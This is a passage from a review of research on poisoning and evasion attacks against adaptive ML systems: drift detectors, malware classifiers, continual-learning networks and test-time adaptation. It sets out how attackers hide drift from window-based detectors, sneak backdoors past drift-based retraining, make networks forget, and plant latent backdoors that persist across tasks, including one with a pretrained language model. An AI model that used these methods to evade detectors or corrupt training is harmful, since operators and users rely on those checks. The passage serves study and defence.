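An attacker can also obstruct adaptation to a real change by adding examples of the old concept while the new one is arriving. In the DDM example, suppose a real change raises the classifier's error from 0.10 to 0.15. Without interference, DDM would signal drift after about 700 examples. If the attacker supplies 16% of the stream, all of it easy examples that the old classifier gets right, the measured error on new data is only $0.84 \times 0.15 = 0.126$. DDM then gives a warning but, on average, no drift signal, so the system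 trains a replacement and never puts it into service. The attacker's examples can all be genuine and correctly labelled, so checking labels would not reveal the attack. In milder cases, the system still adapts, but the old examples make it do so slowly or incompletely.

Finally, an attacker can waste the labelling budget. Many organisations can label only a small part of their data, so they have an expert label the examples that seem most informative, and examples that seem to come from a new concept rank high. If a team can analyse 500 files a month and an attacker submits 300 strange but harmless ones that reach the top of the list, the team has time for only 200 others. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that recognising such examples as hostile doesn't help, because by then the expert has already spent time on them.

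To measure the effect on accuracy, the researchers injected both kinds of attack into twelve data streams, six artificial and six real, with between 1 million and 9.6 million examples each. They tested five existing detectors, including two variants of DDM, and a more robust one of their own. The instance-based attacks flipped 5% to 25% of the labels. Up to 10%, the systems with existing detectors lost accuracy but remained usable, while at higher rates many of them came close to random guessing. The concept-based attacks inserted between 10 and 100 false concepts of 250 examples each, and the systems with existing detectors all ended up doing worse than random guessing.

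The largest concept-based attack used 25,000 examples, which is 2.5% of the shortest stream and about 0.3% of the longest, so coherence seems to matter far more than quantity. But it is surprising that so few false examples could keep a classifier below chance, since one that keeps learning should recover when millions of normal examples follow. The finding needs independent confirmation. The summary robustness scores are also hard to interpret because Korycki and Krawczyk define the score as the share of performance lost to the attack but then treat higher scores as better.

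### Streams that drift without an alarm

Adding old examples hides a change from a detector that counts errors. Other detectors compare the data directly, usually by testing whether a recent window has the same distribution as a reference window. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows which changes such a detector has to miss, however good its statistical test is.

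The weakness is that the test compares each window as a whole. If the distribution changes within both windows but the overall mix is the same, there is nothing to detect. Drift goes unnoticed if this holds for every pair of windows that the detector compares. What that requires depends on how the detector chooses its reference:

- Two neighbouring windows of equal length that both move forward: the data must change in a cycle exactly one window long.
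- A fixed reference window from the start of the stream: after the reference period, the data must change in a cycle as long as the recent window, and the average over a cycle must match the average in the reference window.
- A reference window that starts with an initial period and keeps growing: the data may change in any way during the initial period, but must then stay constant at the average of that period.

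Hinder and colleagues prove that these conditions are necessary and sufficient when the detector has unlimited data and therefore no sampling error. They assume that the detector repeats its comparison after every data point. If it only compares whole blocks of data, an attacker can hide any change within a block.

An attacker can hide drift from a detector that compares two neighbouring windows of 100 examples by alternating blocks of 50 examples from ordinary traffic, $P$, with blocks of 50 from a different kind of traffic, $Q$. Any 100 consecutive examples contain exactly 50 of each, so the windows always match, even though the distribution switches every 50 examples. Hinder and colleagues give a general recipe for other arrangements of windows. Let $v_i$ be the probability that example $i$ comes from $P$. Each pair of windows gives one linear equation, which requires the average of $v_i$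 to be the same in both. Any solution that isn't constant, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, produces a stream with hidden drift.

They tested this on artificial streams of 1,000 examples, with 500 runs for each combination of stream and detector. The detector shuffled the data 2,500 times to estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. That estimate is the p-value, and a value near 0 means the detector has found the drift. The table shows the smallest p-value in each run for the periodic stream, leaving out the lowest and highest tenth of the runs.

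| Reference window | Range of smallest p-values | Drift found? |
|---|---|---|
| Slides along, 100 examples | 0.27 to 0.39 | no |
| Fixed, first 100 examples | 0.28 to 0.63 | no |
| Fixed, first 150 examples | 0.00 | yes |
| Growing, from 100 examples | 0.00 | yes |

Lengthening the fixed reference window from 100 to 150 examples exposed the drift. In the construction above, the first 150 examples contain 100 from $P$ and 50 from $Q$, so the reference window no longer matches the even mix in the recent window. The results agreed with the theory in all but one case across the streams and detectors tested.

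These results limit what an attacker can hide. With sliding windows, the cycle has to be present from the beginning. If a stream of pure $P$ turns into the alternating pattern, the first mixed windows differ from the pure ones before them, and the detector can notice. The attacker would have to be active while the operator collects the reference data, or introduce the pattern so weakly that it disappears in the noise. An attacker cannot hide a lasting switch from $P$ to $Q$ with either a sliding or a fixed reference window. The method suits an attacker who sends hostile traffic in regular bursts and knows the window length. Combining detectors with different windows makes the attack harder because the stream has to meet the conditions for all of them. Hinder and colleagues caution that the hidden streams may be numerically unstable.

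Patterns that mislead a drift detector can also arise without an attacker. In a water distribution network, a leak shows up as drift in the pressure readings, but consumption also follows a weekly cycle. Hinder and colleagues found that a detector with one-day windows reacted to weekends, while one with one-week windows reacted mainly to the leak. The operator can therefore choose a window that hides harmless cycles, but that choice would also help an attacker who imitates the weekly rhythm.

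Some detectors test each feature separately and miss changes in how features are related. Suppose two settings are each switched on in half of all network connections, independently. If an attack means they are always switched on together, but each is still on in half of connections, a detector that checks them one at a time finds no change.

### Malware and intrusion detectors

In malware detection, a drift detector often has to assess individual files, because new programs appear all the time and analysts can examine only a few. The detector ranks incoming files by how much they differ from the training data. Analysts examine the highest-ranked files, and the system then adds files from the top of the ranking to its training set. An analyst can therefore catch malware that the classifier misses, if the file is unusual enough to rank highly. But an attacker can also get poisoned files into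 the training set by making them look unusual.

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, attacked a malware classifier and a drift detector together, using one dataset of Windows programs and one of Android apps. In most experiments, analysts checked the 500 most unusual files from a month, about 8% of the Windows files and 12% of the Android apps. An attack succeeded if the classifier labelled the malware harmless and the file stayed out of the top 500.

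The simulated attacker knows 10% of the original training data and uses it to build substitute models. The attacker then looks for one set of changes that works on any malware file. These changes may only add things, such as unused space or extra function calls, because removing parts could break the program. For Windows programs, the attacker can alter only 17 of the 2,381 features.

That was enough to defeat the classifier alone. When each of the 17 features could change by up to a quarter of its range, 77.7% of the Windows malware passed as harmless. When they could change by the full range, all of it passed. For Android malware, the attack succeeded 72.1% of the time when it could add up to 50 features and 98.9% of the time when it could add up to 500.

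When Yang and colleagues added a drift detector, the attacks' success depended on how the detector measured distance. They tested two detectors. CADE uses an autoencoder trained to place files of the same class close together, and it treats a file as drifting if it lies far from the centre of every class. Against CADE, larger changes helped only up to a point. Very large feature values resembled nothing in the training data, so the autoencoder placed the files far from the harmless class, and the overall success rate fell. Transcendent draws a boundary between malware and harmless files and measures how far a file is from it. A file deep on the harmless side counts as typical even if no real program is near it, so large changes designed to fool the classifier worked better against Transcendent than against CADE. The attacks succeeded much more often when Transcendent took its measurements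 from a copy of the classifier's own network instead of an autoencoder.

For the poisoning attack, Yang and colleagues used the same changes as a backdoor trigger. The attacker adds the trigger to harmless programs and uploads them to a public threat-intelligence platform where the victim collects training data. This is clean-label poisoning, because the programs are harmless. The drift detector selects the most unusual ones for retraining, and the retrained classifier learns to associate the trigger with harmless software.

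Poisoning raised the attack's success rate only with weaker triggers. The strongest trigger got all Windows malware carrying it past the classifier, both without poisoning and after retraining with 100 poisoned programs. With changes of up to a quarter of the range, 1,000 poisoned files raised the success rate from 77.7% to 85.5%. For Android apps with up to 50 added features, 4,000 poisoned files raised it from 72.1% to about 88%. These gains are moderate for so many uploads, and the figures don't account for the drift detector.

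When the detector was included, adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attack less successful. The autoencoder has to reconstruct each file, so it must keep the poisoned files distinguishable from one another. Yang and colleagues argue that there isn't enough room for all of them near the centre of the harmless class, so the retrained autoencoder moves files with the trigger outwards. In one Windows experiment with a small autoencoder, their average distance from that centre rose from 1.15 with 100 poisoned files to 2.33 with 1,000. With a larger autoencoder the distance fell slightly, so a defender can't rely on the effect. In the experiments, every file added at retraining came from the attacker, but in practice genuine new files would also take up room near the centre.

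Intrusion detectors that learn from network traffic have a similar problem. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* that a drift detector like DDM can miss this kind of poison, because the error rate doesn't rise if the classifier still labels the poisoned examples correctly. Detectors that compare distributions need many drifting examples before they react, so a few poisoned ones can go unnoticed among naturally drifting data. When the natural drift triggers retraining, the poisoned examples enter the training set with the rest of the data.

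Yudin and colleagues tested such backdoors on network traffic and Android malware. For network traffic, they trained models to separate ordinary applications, such as Gmail and Skype, from the traffic that botnets use to receive commands. They placed a 100-byte trigger in 5% of the harmless training samples. In the eight models they report, 77% to 86% of hostile traffic with the trigger passed as harmless, while accuracy on clean data stayed above 97%. These figures somewhat overstate the attack's success, because they trained twelve models and kept only those with a success rate above 75%. For Android malware, with a trigger in 2% of the samples, the success rate was 59% to 73%, and accuracy on clean data was at least 98%.

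Despite the paper's title, the experiments didn't include a retraining cycle. Yudin and colleagues planted the backdoors beforehand, then tested the finished models on poisoned samples and on samples from families missing from the training data, which stood in for natural drift. The success rates therefore apply once the poison is in the training set, and they don't show how often a drift detector would select poisoned samples for retraining. When Yudin and colleagues applied CADE to the Android data, poisoned and naturally drifting samples were scattered across the same regions of its compressed space, so a distance threshold that selects new malware families for retraining would probably select poisoned samples too.

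## What happens to neural networks that learn one task after another?

The detectors in the previous sections did the same job while their data changed, but in continual learning a neural network has to learn new tasks as well. It might learn to tell cats from dogs, then ships from trucks, and afterwards it should still recognise all four. In class-incremental learning, the network has to choose among all the classes it has learned so far. Task-incremental learning is usually easier, because the network also receives the task number and only has to choose among that task's classes.

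### Forgetting and its remedies

Gradient descent only reduces the error on the current batch, so when the batches contain only ships and trucks, an update can ruin the network's ability to tell cats from dogs without increasing that error. McCloskey and Cohen described this effect, known as catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. Retraining on all the data would prevent it, but that takes storage and computing time, and the old data may no longer be available.

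One remedy is to penalise changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. The best-known method of this kind is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. After the network has learned a task, EWC stores each weight $\theta_i^*$ and a measure of its importance, $F_i$. Training on the next task then minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2.$$

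The importance $F_i$ comes from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. It measures how strongly the network's predictions on the old task respond to a small change in weight $i$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between keeping old skills and learning new ones.

Suppose a weight $\theta$ was 0 after the old task and the error on the new task is $(\theta - 1)^2$, so the new task alone would move it to 1. With the penalty, the weight ends at $1/(1 + \lambda F)$. A weight with $\lambda F = 9$ moves only to 0.1, while a weight of no importance moves to 1. A related method, Learning without Forgetting (LwF), penalises changes in the network's output instead, so that while the network trains on new images, its predictions for the old classes stay close to those it made before.

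The other remedy is replay, which mixes examples of earlier tasks into the new training data. Some methods keep a small store of real examples, and others train a second network to generate imitations. The generative version that *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) tested typically gives the real examples of task $\tau$ a weight of $1/\tau$ and the generated ones the rest, so by the fifth task, 80% of the weight falls on generated examples.

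An attacker can exploit both remedies. EWC stores numbers about the old task but no examples of it, so later training has no old examples to correct anything false the network learned about that task. Replay stores examples, but the network trains on them repeatedly, including any poisoned ones.

### Forcing a network to forget

Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020) and Umer and Polikar (2021) used a backdoor to make a network fail on a task it had already learned. While the network trains on a later task, the attacker adds images with a faint pattern and a wrong label to the training data. The network then misclassifies images from the old task that contain the pattern. Umer and Polikar called this a false memory, and poisoning 1% of the training data was enough to create one. As with other backdoors planted through data, the attacker must be able to tamper with the training data and later add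 the pattern to the network's inputs, but doesn't need access to the model itself.

Liu and Ditzler wanted the network to fail on ordinary images of the old task. One way is label flipping, here with old images that the attacker mislabels and adds to the data of a later task. Their own attack, PACOL, leaves all labels correct and makes small changes to images of the new task. A step of gradient descent depends on the data only through the gradient, so PACOL looks for a change $\delta$ that makes a new image produce nearly the same gradient as a mislabelled old one:

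$$\nabla_\theta L(x_{\text{new}} + \delta,\; y_{\text{new}}) \approx \nabla_\theta L(x_{\text{old}},\; y_{\text{wrong}}).$$

Liu and Ditzler trained networks on five tasks in a row, poisoned the fourth and fifth, and measured accuracy on the first. The strongest attacker knows the network's weights and the training data of both the old and the new task. The weakest doesn't know the network's architecture and trains a substitute network on other examples of the old task. The table shows accuracy on the first task when 5% of the later data was poisoned. Synaptic intelligence is another method that penalises changes to important weights. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

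| Method and benchmark | No attack | PACOL, model known | PACOL, model unknown | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, rotated MNIST digits | 63.2% | 55.7% | 59.6% | 33.0% |
| Synaptic intelligence, rotated MNIST digits | 54.5% | 42.4% | 47.0% | 21.4% |
| Generative replay, rotated MNIST digits | 93.3% | 83.4% | 87.0% | 16.5% |
| Generative replay, MNIST in pairs of digits | 87.1% | 65.7% | 63.7% | 4.3% |
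| Generative replay, SVHN in pairs of digits | 71.0% | 59.8% | 58.8% | 14.7% |

Knowing the model helped the attacker surprisingly little. With generative replay, an attacker using a substitute network sometimes did as much damage as one with full knowledge of the model. On CIFAR-10, though, PACOL had little effect. With 3% poison, accuracy on the first task fell from 78.3% to about 76%, while label flipping lowered it to 71.9%.

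Label flipping did far more harm than PACOL. It hurt generative replay most, even though that method had remembered the first task best. A plausible reason is that poison from the fourth task corrupts the labels of the examples that the system generates for the fifth, so replay repeats the error. But mislabelled images are easier to detect. In a test on rotated digits, four outlier filters working on the raw images caught between 19% and 98% of the mislabelled examples at the largest filtering budget, but only 7% to 18% of PACOL's examples.

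Unlike PACOL, BrainWash (Abbasi et al., 2024) doesn't require examples of the old task. The attacker has the trained model and the current task's data, and uses the model to reconstruct rough approximations of the old data. The attacker then adds limited noise to the current images so that training on them makes the model forget earlier tasks. A "reckless" version accepts worse performance on the current task as well, while a "cautious" version tries to preserve that performance, which makes the attack less noticeable.

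*Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) compared these attacks on CIFAR-10, using a network that replays stored examples. From the time the network learned each earlier task to the end of training, its accuracy on that task fell by an average of 75.4 points under BrainWash and 68.7 points under PACOL. The same replay method lost 55.1 points without any attack in the paper's main experiments, so much of this forgetting would have happened anyway. The comparison between the attacks is rough because the attackers had different kinds of access.

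### Blurred images in a single task

An attacker may not need access to the model or any old data. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) let the attacker control only the images of one task. The attacker applies an ordinary image corruption, such as Gaussian blur, and leaves the labels correct. This could happen if a company buys the data for each update from a different supplier and one is dishonest.

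Pawlak and colleagues tried two main versions of the attack. In the first, the attacker blurs every image in the task. In the second, which they call a bait, the attacker blurs the images in only half of the classes. The network can then tell many of the classes apart by whether the image is blurred, without learning what the objects look like.

The main experiments used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The network learned 50 classes in the first task and ten in each of the five that followed, and the attacker poisoned the fourth task. The table gives the final accuracy on clean test images with LwF, averaged over five runs. (The figures for earlier tasks under attack follow from the reported averages and differences.)

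| Fourth task | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 30.6% | 61.7% | 69.7% | 48.8% |
| All classes blurred | 17.3% | 45.5% | 68.6% | 39.1% |
| Half of the classes blurred | 23.5% | 44.3% | 62.3% | 39.9% |

Blurring a whole task mostly damaged what the network had learned before. The bait damaged old and new learning about equally, although it altered only half as many images. On CIFAR-10, the bait lowered overall accuracy from 60.5% to 46.0%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has larger images and 200 classes, blurring a whole task lowered overall accuracy from 41.3% to 29.7%. With EWC, however, neither attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by more than about two points. Accuracy with EWC was only 33.9% there without an attack, which left less room for it to fall.

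Stronger protection shifted some of the damage from later tasks to earlier ones. When Pawlak and colleagues raised LwF's penalty tenfold, the bait's effect on later tasks shrank from 12.6 to 7.4 points, but its effect on earlier tasks grew from 3.1 to 7.1. An operator therefore can't avoid the attack by making the network more resistant to change, short of stopping it from learning altogether.

Checking accuracy after each task doesn't reveal the attack either. The defender usually holds back part of the new data for this check, and if the attacker supplied the data, the held-back images are blurred too. The network does reasonably well on them and badly on clean images, which the defender doesn't have.

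Pawlak and colleagues propose a defence with three steps:

1. Save the network's weights before each new task.
2. Train on the task, then test whether the training changed the network in a suspicious way.
3. If it did, restore the saved weights and skip the task.

They run the task's images through the network before and after training and measure how far the average activation of each layer has moved. They add up these distances layer by layer, and the running total rises more steeply with poisoned data than with clean data. To set the threshold, they train several times on one early task that they assume to be clean and take, for example, the 90th percentile of the resulting slopes. Like the check in Hu and Duan's theory, this test looks for updates that change the model in an unusual way.

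With that threshold, the test detected 85% of the fully blurred tasks and 70% of the baits, and it wrongly flagged about 2% of clean tasks. Pawlak and colleagues describe their test set as 92% clean, but the detection rates they report fit a set of about 45 clean and 20 poisoned tasks. Poison would probably be much rarer in practice. If one task in 100 contained a bait, the test would raise about 29 alarms in 1,000 tasks. Only 7 would be correct, and the other 22 would make the system skip legitimate tasks. The defence also depends on the early task being clean, and in a separate CIFAR-10 experiment, poisoning the first task did the most lasting harm.

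### Attacking the replay

Replay gives the attacker two more targets, the replayed examples and the procedure that selects them. In 2023, Kang, Shi and Zhang attacked the examples by adding a pattern to the training images. The pattern affects which label the classifier assigns, but the network that generates images for replay fails to reproduce it. When the system later replays generated images, the pattern is missing and the classifier assigns the wrong labels. The attack takes effect during a later task, after the poisoned data are gone.

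Sharshar and colleagues attacked the selection of stored examples for replay. Their attacker is an insider, or an intruder who has taken over the service that makes the selection. This attacker can't alter images, labels or weights, but can read the stored labels and a log of the size of the network's error on each example. The operator checks that the number of replayed examples stays the same and that their mix of classes stays close to the mix in the store.

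The attack uses the logged errors to give each class a score $u_c$, which estimates how much harm replaying that class more often would do. The attacker multiplies the normal share of each class by $e^{\alpha u_c}$ and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A larger $\alpha$ shifts the replay further towards the classes with high scores, and the attacker raises $\alpha$ until the mix is as far from normal as the operator's check permits. Replaying some classes more often leaves less replay for the others, and the network forgets those. A second version of the attack measures the distance between the normal and altered mixes by the share of examples that would have to change class. The experiments capped this share at 10%. With 50 replayed examples from ten equally common classes, the attacker could drop one class from the replay completely and double another.

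Sharshar and colleagues tested four replay methods on four image benchmarks with five runs each. The table gives the final average accuracy for plain experience replay and for ER-ACE, a variant that reduces how much learning new classes disrupts old ones. CORe50 contains 50 classes of objects.

| Benchmark | Plain replay, no attack | Plain replay, attacked | ER-ACE, no attack | ER-ACE, attacked |
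|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.4% | 29.3% | 65.2% | 34.2% |
| CORe50 | 55.4% | 32.5% | 68.7% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.2% | 20.3% | 44.2% | 23.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 17.0% | 8.2% | 23.5% | 13.1% |

The attack cut accuracy by roughly half in most cases, including with larger or more modern networks. On CIFAR-100, a small vision transformer's accuracy fell from 48.1% to 25.6%. Even when the attacker's record of the class mix was 500 training steps out of date, ER-ACE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 36.8%, though the attack became easier to detect.

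The detection figures are hard to reconcile with this damage. The attack should use the operator's whole tolerance, but on CIFAR-10, 95% of batches used at most 1% to 10% of it, depending on the replay method and the version of the attack. In the version that counts examples, swapping just one of the 50 would use 20%. The mix of classes can therefore hardly have changed in almost every batch. The choice of examples within each class doesn't explain the damage either, since preferring examples with large errors, without shifting the classes, raised ER-ACE's accuracy from 65.2% to 68.6%. Someone who controls replay can probably make a network forget, but whether they can do it this thoroughly while passing the audit will remain uncertain until other researchers reproduce the result.

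### Blocking a later task

Pawlak and colleagues' attacker damages later learning without knowing what the network will be taught. Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, studied an attacker who knows of a particular future class and wants to stop the network from learning it. Their example is a cancer detection system that has to learn new types of cancer as researchers identify them. An attacker who knows which type comes next could poison the data in the current update to keep the system from learning that type.

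The researchers tested six attacks on networks that learned MNIST and CIFAR-10 over ten training rounds, with one new class in each round. On CIFAR-10 they used three continual-learning methods: iCaRL and ER-ACE, which replay stored examples, and DER, which adds a new part to the network in each round and freezes the old parts. They carried out about 4,500 runs, half of them without an attack for comparison.

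The simplest attack, label exchange, worked best. The attacker gives the images of one round the label of a later one, so the network first learns, for example, that a handwritten 2 is a 9. It then has trouble learning real nines when they arrive with correct labels. On MNIST, accuracy on the later class fell for every pair of rounds, by up to 62 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, it fell by up to 40 points with DER, and strongly for all but one class with the other two methods. The attacker must control a whole round of data and know the name of a future class, but doesn't need access to the model.

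This attack should be easy to prevent, because it makes a class appear in the training data before it is meant to be introduced. Avalanche, the software library Kluss and Bunzel used, sorts and checks the data automatically, and they needed several attempts to get around this and run the attack.

In a second attack, the attacker keeps the labels but replaces the images with those of a later class. This was most effective on MNIST when the attacker poisoned the first round and the target class came much later, causing a loss of up to 60 points. On CIFAR-10 it barely affected how well DER learned the later class, but with all three methods it increased forgetting of the poisoned class, by up to about 25 points.

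The other four attacks modify images without changing their labels, and they require a copy of the model. Two of them poison the round they are meant to block, and in most cases they brought accuracy on that round's class close to zero. The other two poison the round before. This would be the most worrying kind of delayed failure, because the blocked round's data are clean, but the results were weak and uneven. With one of these attacks, iCaRL learned the later class better in five of eight cases. With the other, accuracy on the later class usually changed little and fell by at most about 10 points. Both attacks mainly harmed the class whose images the attacker had modified.

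Kluss and Bunzel set a generous limit on changes to the images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it allows the values of all pixels to change by an average of about 11% of the full brightness range. They still consider the modified images hard to distinguish from the originals. With a stricter limit, the effect on later rounds would probably be even weaker.

### Backdoors that survive new tasks

Forgetting can also help the defender. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) planted three standard backdoors in the first of five CIFAR-10 tasks and tracked them as the network learned the rest. One used a fixed patch (the BadNets attack), one a patch that varied from image to image, and one an almost invisible pattern on correctly labelled images. All three worked at first and then faded. In an example with generative replay, the trigger was supposed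 to make the network classify a dog as a cat. The almost invisible pattern stopped working by the second task, the fixed patch by the third and the varying patch by the fourth.

The decline was slower than this one image suggests. Averaged over all five tasks with LwF, the standard backdoors still succeeded 73% to 75% of the time, so a defender may have to wait a long time for new training to remove a backdoor.

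To find out why the backdoors faded, Guo and colleagues tracked the 200 neurons that mattered most for the first task and 200 random ones over four more tasks. The weights of the important neurons changed by 0.05 on average, and those of the random neurons by 0.36. Different tasks also relied on largely different neurons, with an overlap of at most 6.4%. An ordinary backdoor can end up anywhere in the network, including in weights that the next task overwrites.

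Their latent backdoor places the hidden behaviour in the neurons that will change least. The attacker controls the training of a single task and can't observe the later ones, so can't measure stability directly. But the neurons that matter most for the current task turn out to be largely the stable ones, and the attacker can identify them with the same Fisher measure that EWC uses. The attack selects roughly the top 2% of neurons, adds a small value to the weights of most of them, and trains the network to respond to the trigger. The training loss is

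$$L(x^+, y^+) + \max\bigl(0,\; L(x, y) - \varepsilon\bigr),$$

where $x^+$ is an image with the trigger, $y^+$ is the label the attacker wants, and $(x, y)$ is a clean example. The second term is zero as long as the error on clean data stays below $\varepsilon$, so the network keeps its normal accuracy. After that, the defences against forgetting protect the backdoor along with the old task. When Guo and colleagues put the trigger into random neurons instead, the attack failed from the second task on.

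The latent backdoor succeeded 90% of the time on average in the comparison with LwF. Across 36 combinations of network, dataset and learning method, the lowest success rate was 82%. Guo and colleagues also started the attack at different tasks and tracked how well it worked over the tasks that followed. The table shows the range of success rates across all tasks and starting points. A-GEM is a replay method, and Permuted MNIST has ten tasks, each with the pixels in a different order.

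| Benchmark and method | Success rates | Average loss per task |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST in five tasks, EWC | 89% to 99% | less than 2 points |
| Permuted MNIST, EWC | 81% to 97% | less than 1.4 points |
| MNIST in five tasks, A-GEM | 94% to 98% | less than 0.8 points |
| Permuted MNIST, A-GEM | 89% to 93% | 0.8 points |

The backdoor still lost a little strength with each task. A loss of one point per task matters little over ten tasks, the most any experiment used, but could matter over fifty. In a test on text, the attacker made a network mistake posts about hockey for posts about baseball when they contained a baseball player's name. The attack's success rate averaged 93.4% over ten tasks and was 85% in the last. When the trigger was a real object, an orange ball in 200 photographs, the attack succeeded 86% of the time with LwF and 82% with generative replay.

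Guo and colleagues also describe a blind backdoor, in which the attacker doesn't take part in the training but tampers with the code that computes the loss, for instance in a public software repository. The code automatically adds triggers to some of the training data and penalises the network if the backdoor weakens. This attack averaged 92% with LwF. In both persistent attacks, the attacker does more than supply bad examples, either changing the training code or training the network for one task, as the publisher of a pretrained model would.

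Two existing defences, SentiNet and I-BAU, lowered the latent backdoor's success rate by at most 2.2%. However, Guo and colleagues had adapted the attack to each defence, so an attacker who doesn't know which defence the operator uses might do worse.

### Weaker attackers and less orderly data

Most of these attacks rely on the network learning each task in isolation. Pawlak and colleagues also trained a network on all the CIFAR-100 classes together. Blurring the same ten classes then lowered accuracy on them from 71.3% to 1.0% but left the other classes unharmed. A store of 2,000 old examples also confined the damage to the poisoned task, although accuracy on that task fell to zero when the attacker blurred all of it. But the attacker in this experiment poisoned only one task, so all the older examples in the store were clean. A supplier who contributes to many updates could poison the store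 as well.

Clear task boundaries also help the attacker. Blurred images do serious damage only if the attacker blurs nearly all the images in the affected classes. Blurring 80% had much less effect than blurring all of them. One dishonest supplier can blur that many if each update comes from a single source, but would struggle to if every update mixes data from many sources. A company that regularly retrains its spam filter on old and new messages together is closer to the joint training experiment, so the damage to unrelated skills would probably be small.

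The benchmarks are a further reason for caution. Most of the images measure 32 by 32 pixels or less, and several of the networks performed poorly even without an attack. Plain replay reached only 17% on Tiny ImageNet. An operator would be unlikely to deploy such a system, and a stronger learner might forget less under attack, or might lose more accuracy because it had more to begin with. Of the experiments covered here, only Guo and colleagues' text experiment used a pretrained language model, and it tested a single learning method.

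The simple attacks depend least on strong assumptions about the attacker. Mislabelled old examples, blurred images and swapped labels all work without access to the model, and they did more damage than most of the sophisticated attacks. They are also the easiest to find with filters, clean test images or a check for classes that shouldn't exist yet, if the operator has kept some trustworthy old data. Ordinary backdoors probably also fade when a weaker attacker plants them, but only if the attacker poisons the data just once. Someone who can contribute to every update could plant the backdoor again each time, without controlling the training code or the weights.

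## Can an attacker change the parameters without poisoning labelled data?

An attacker can change a model's parameters without poisoning labelled data by sending the model unlabelled inputs, submitting updates to a shared model, or altering the memory or files that hold the weights.

### Models that adapt to the inputs they judge

A classifier that learned road signs in clear weather makes more mistakes in fog. Labels for foggy pictures may arrive late or never, so some systems use test-time adaptation, which updates a deployed model on the unlabelled inputs that it is asked to judge. Many of these methods change only the batch normalisation layers, a small part of the network. Such a layer rescales each internal signal $x$ to

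$$z = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the signal's mean and variance and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ during training. A conventional model keeps all these values fixed afterwards. Fog shifts the signals, so an adaptive model recalculates $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from the inputs it receives.

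The new mean and variance apply to every input in the batch, so one user's images can affect another user's results. Suppose a signal has mean 0 and variance 1 across ordinary images, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0, and the network treats a positive $z$ as evidence for one class and a negative $z$ as evidence for another. An attacker submits 10 of the 200 images in a batch, each with a signal of 10. The batch mean rises from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to about 2.4. Someone else's image with a signal of 0.4 now gets a $z$ of about −0.04 instead of 0.4, so the network treats the signal as evidence for the wrong class. If ordinary signals follow a bell curve, about 19% of ordinary images have a signal between 0 and 0.5, and their $z$ changes from positive to negative.

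TENT, a widely used method, takes the mean and variance from the current batch. It also adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to reduce the entropy of the model's predictions, $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, where $p_j$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $j$. With two classes, a 50:50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90:10 prediction has an entropy of 0.33. Reducing entropy therefore makes the model more confident in the class it already favours, and no label corrects it if that class is wrong. The batch mean affects only the current batch, but the changes to $\gamma$ and $\beta$ carry over to later batches.

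Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, attacked four adaptation methods without access to the target model's parameters or answers. One method, DUA, keeps a running average of the mean and variance and updates it with every image. Ten images with added random noise were enough to lower a network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images from 76.20% to 41.83%. Another method, TTT, trains the network to recognise how far each incoming image has been rotated. After 100 images designed to disrupt that task, accuracy on blurred CIFAR-10 images fell by 36.9 points to 26.97%. TTT was the easiest of the four to attack because it updates far more of the network than the others. A third method, TENT, was more resistant, and it took 40 batches of 200 poisoned images each to lower its accuracy by about 20 points.

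Clean inputs later repaired most of the damage. In one test with DUA, accuracy on blurred pictures was 64.47% after 20 noisy images followed by 100 clean ones, compared with 58.10% for the same network without adaptation. After 500 clean images, accuracy returned to its normal level of about 66%. Recovery is gradual because DUA gives each new image a small weight, which starts near 0.1 and declines towards 0.005. With the settings that Cong and colleagues used, about 38% of the shift in the running averages remains after 100 clean images and about 5% after 500.

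The attacker can, however, choose when to attack. Accuracy ended at 66.17% when 500 noisy images came before 500 clean ones, but at 44.43% when they came after. Cong and colleagues consider recovery inevitable, but point out that even a temporary failure can cause an accident.

### More realistic attacks on adaptation

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argued that earlier studies had exaggerated the danger. One attack required the model's current weights and other users' images. Cong and colleagues' attack needed neither, but it injected all the poisoned data before adaptation began. Su and colleagues' attacker has only the original model, which is often public, and the service's answers to the attacker's own inputs. The attacker trains a substitute model to imitate those answers and uses it to design the next poisoned images, which reach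 the service mixed with other users' images.

The table shows each adaptation method's highest error rate on corrupted CIFAR-10 images under any of the seven attacks tested, with the poison spread evenly over time. Without adaptation, the error rate was 43.81%.

| Adaptation method | No attack | Most harmful attack |
|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.72% | 73.86% |
| EATA | 18.03% | 45.20% |
| SAR | 18.94% | 26.80% |
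| ROID | 16.37% | 19.12% |
| CoTTA | 16.46% | 18.34% |

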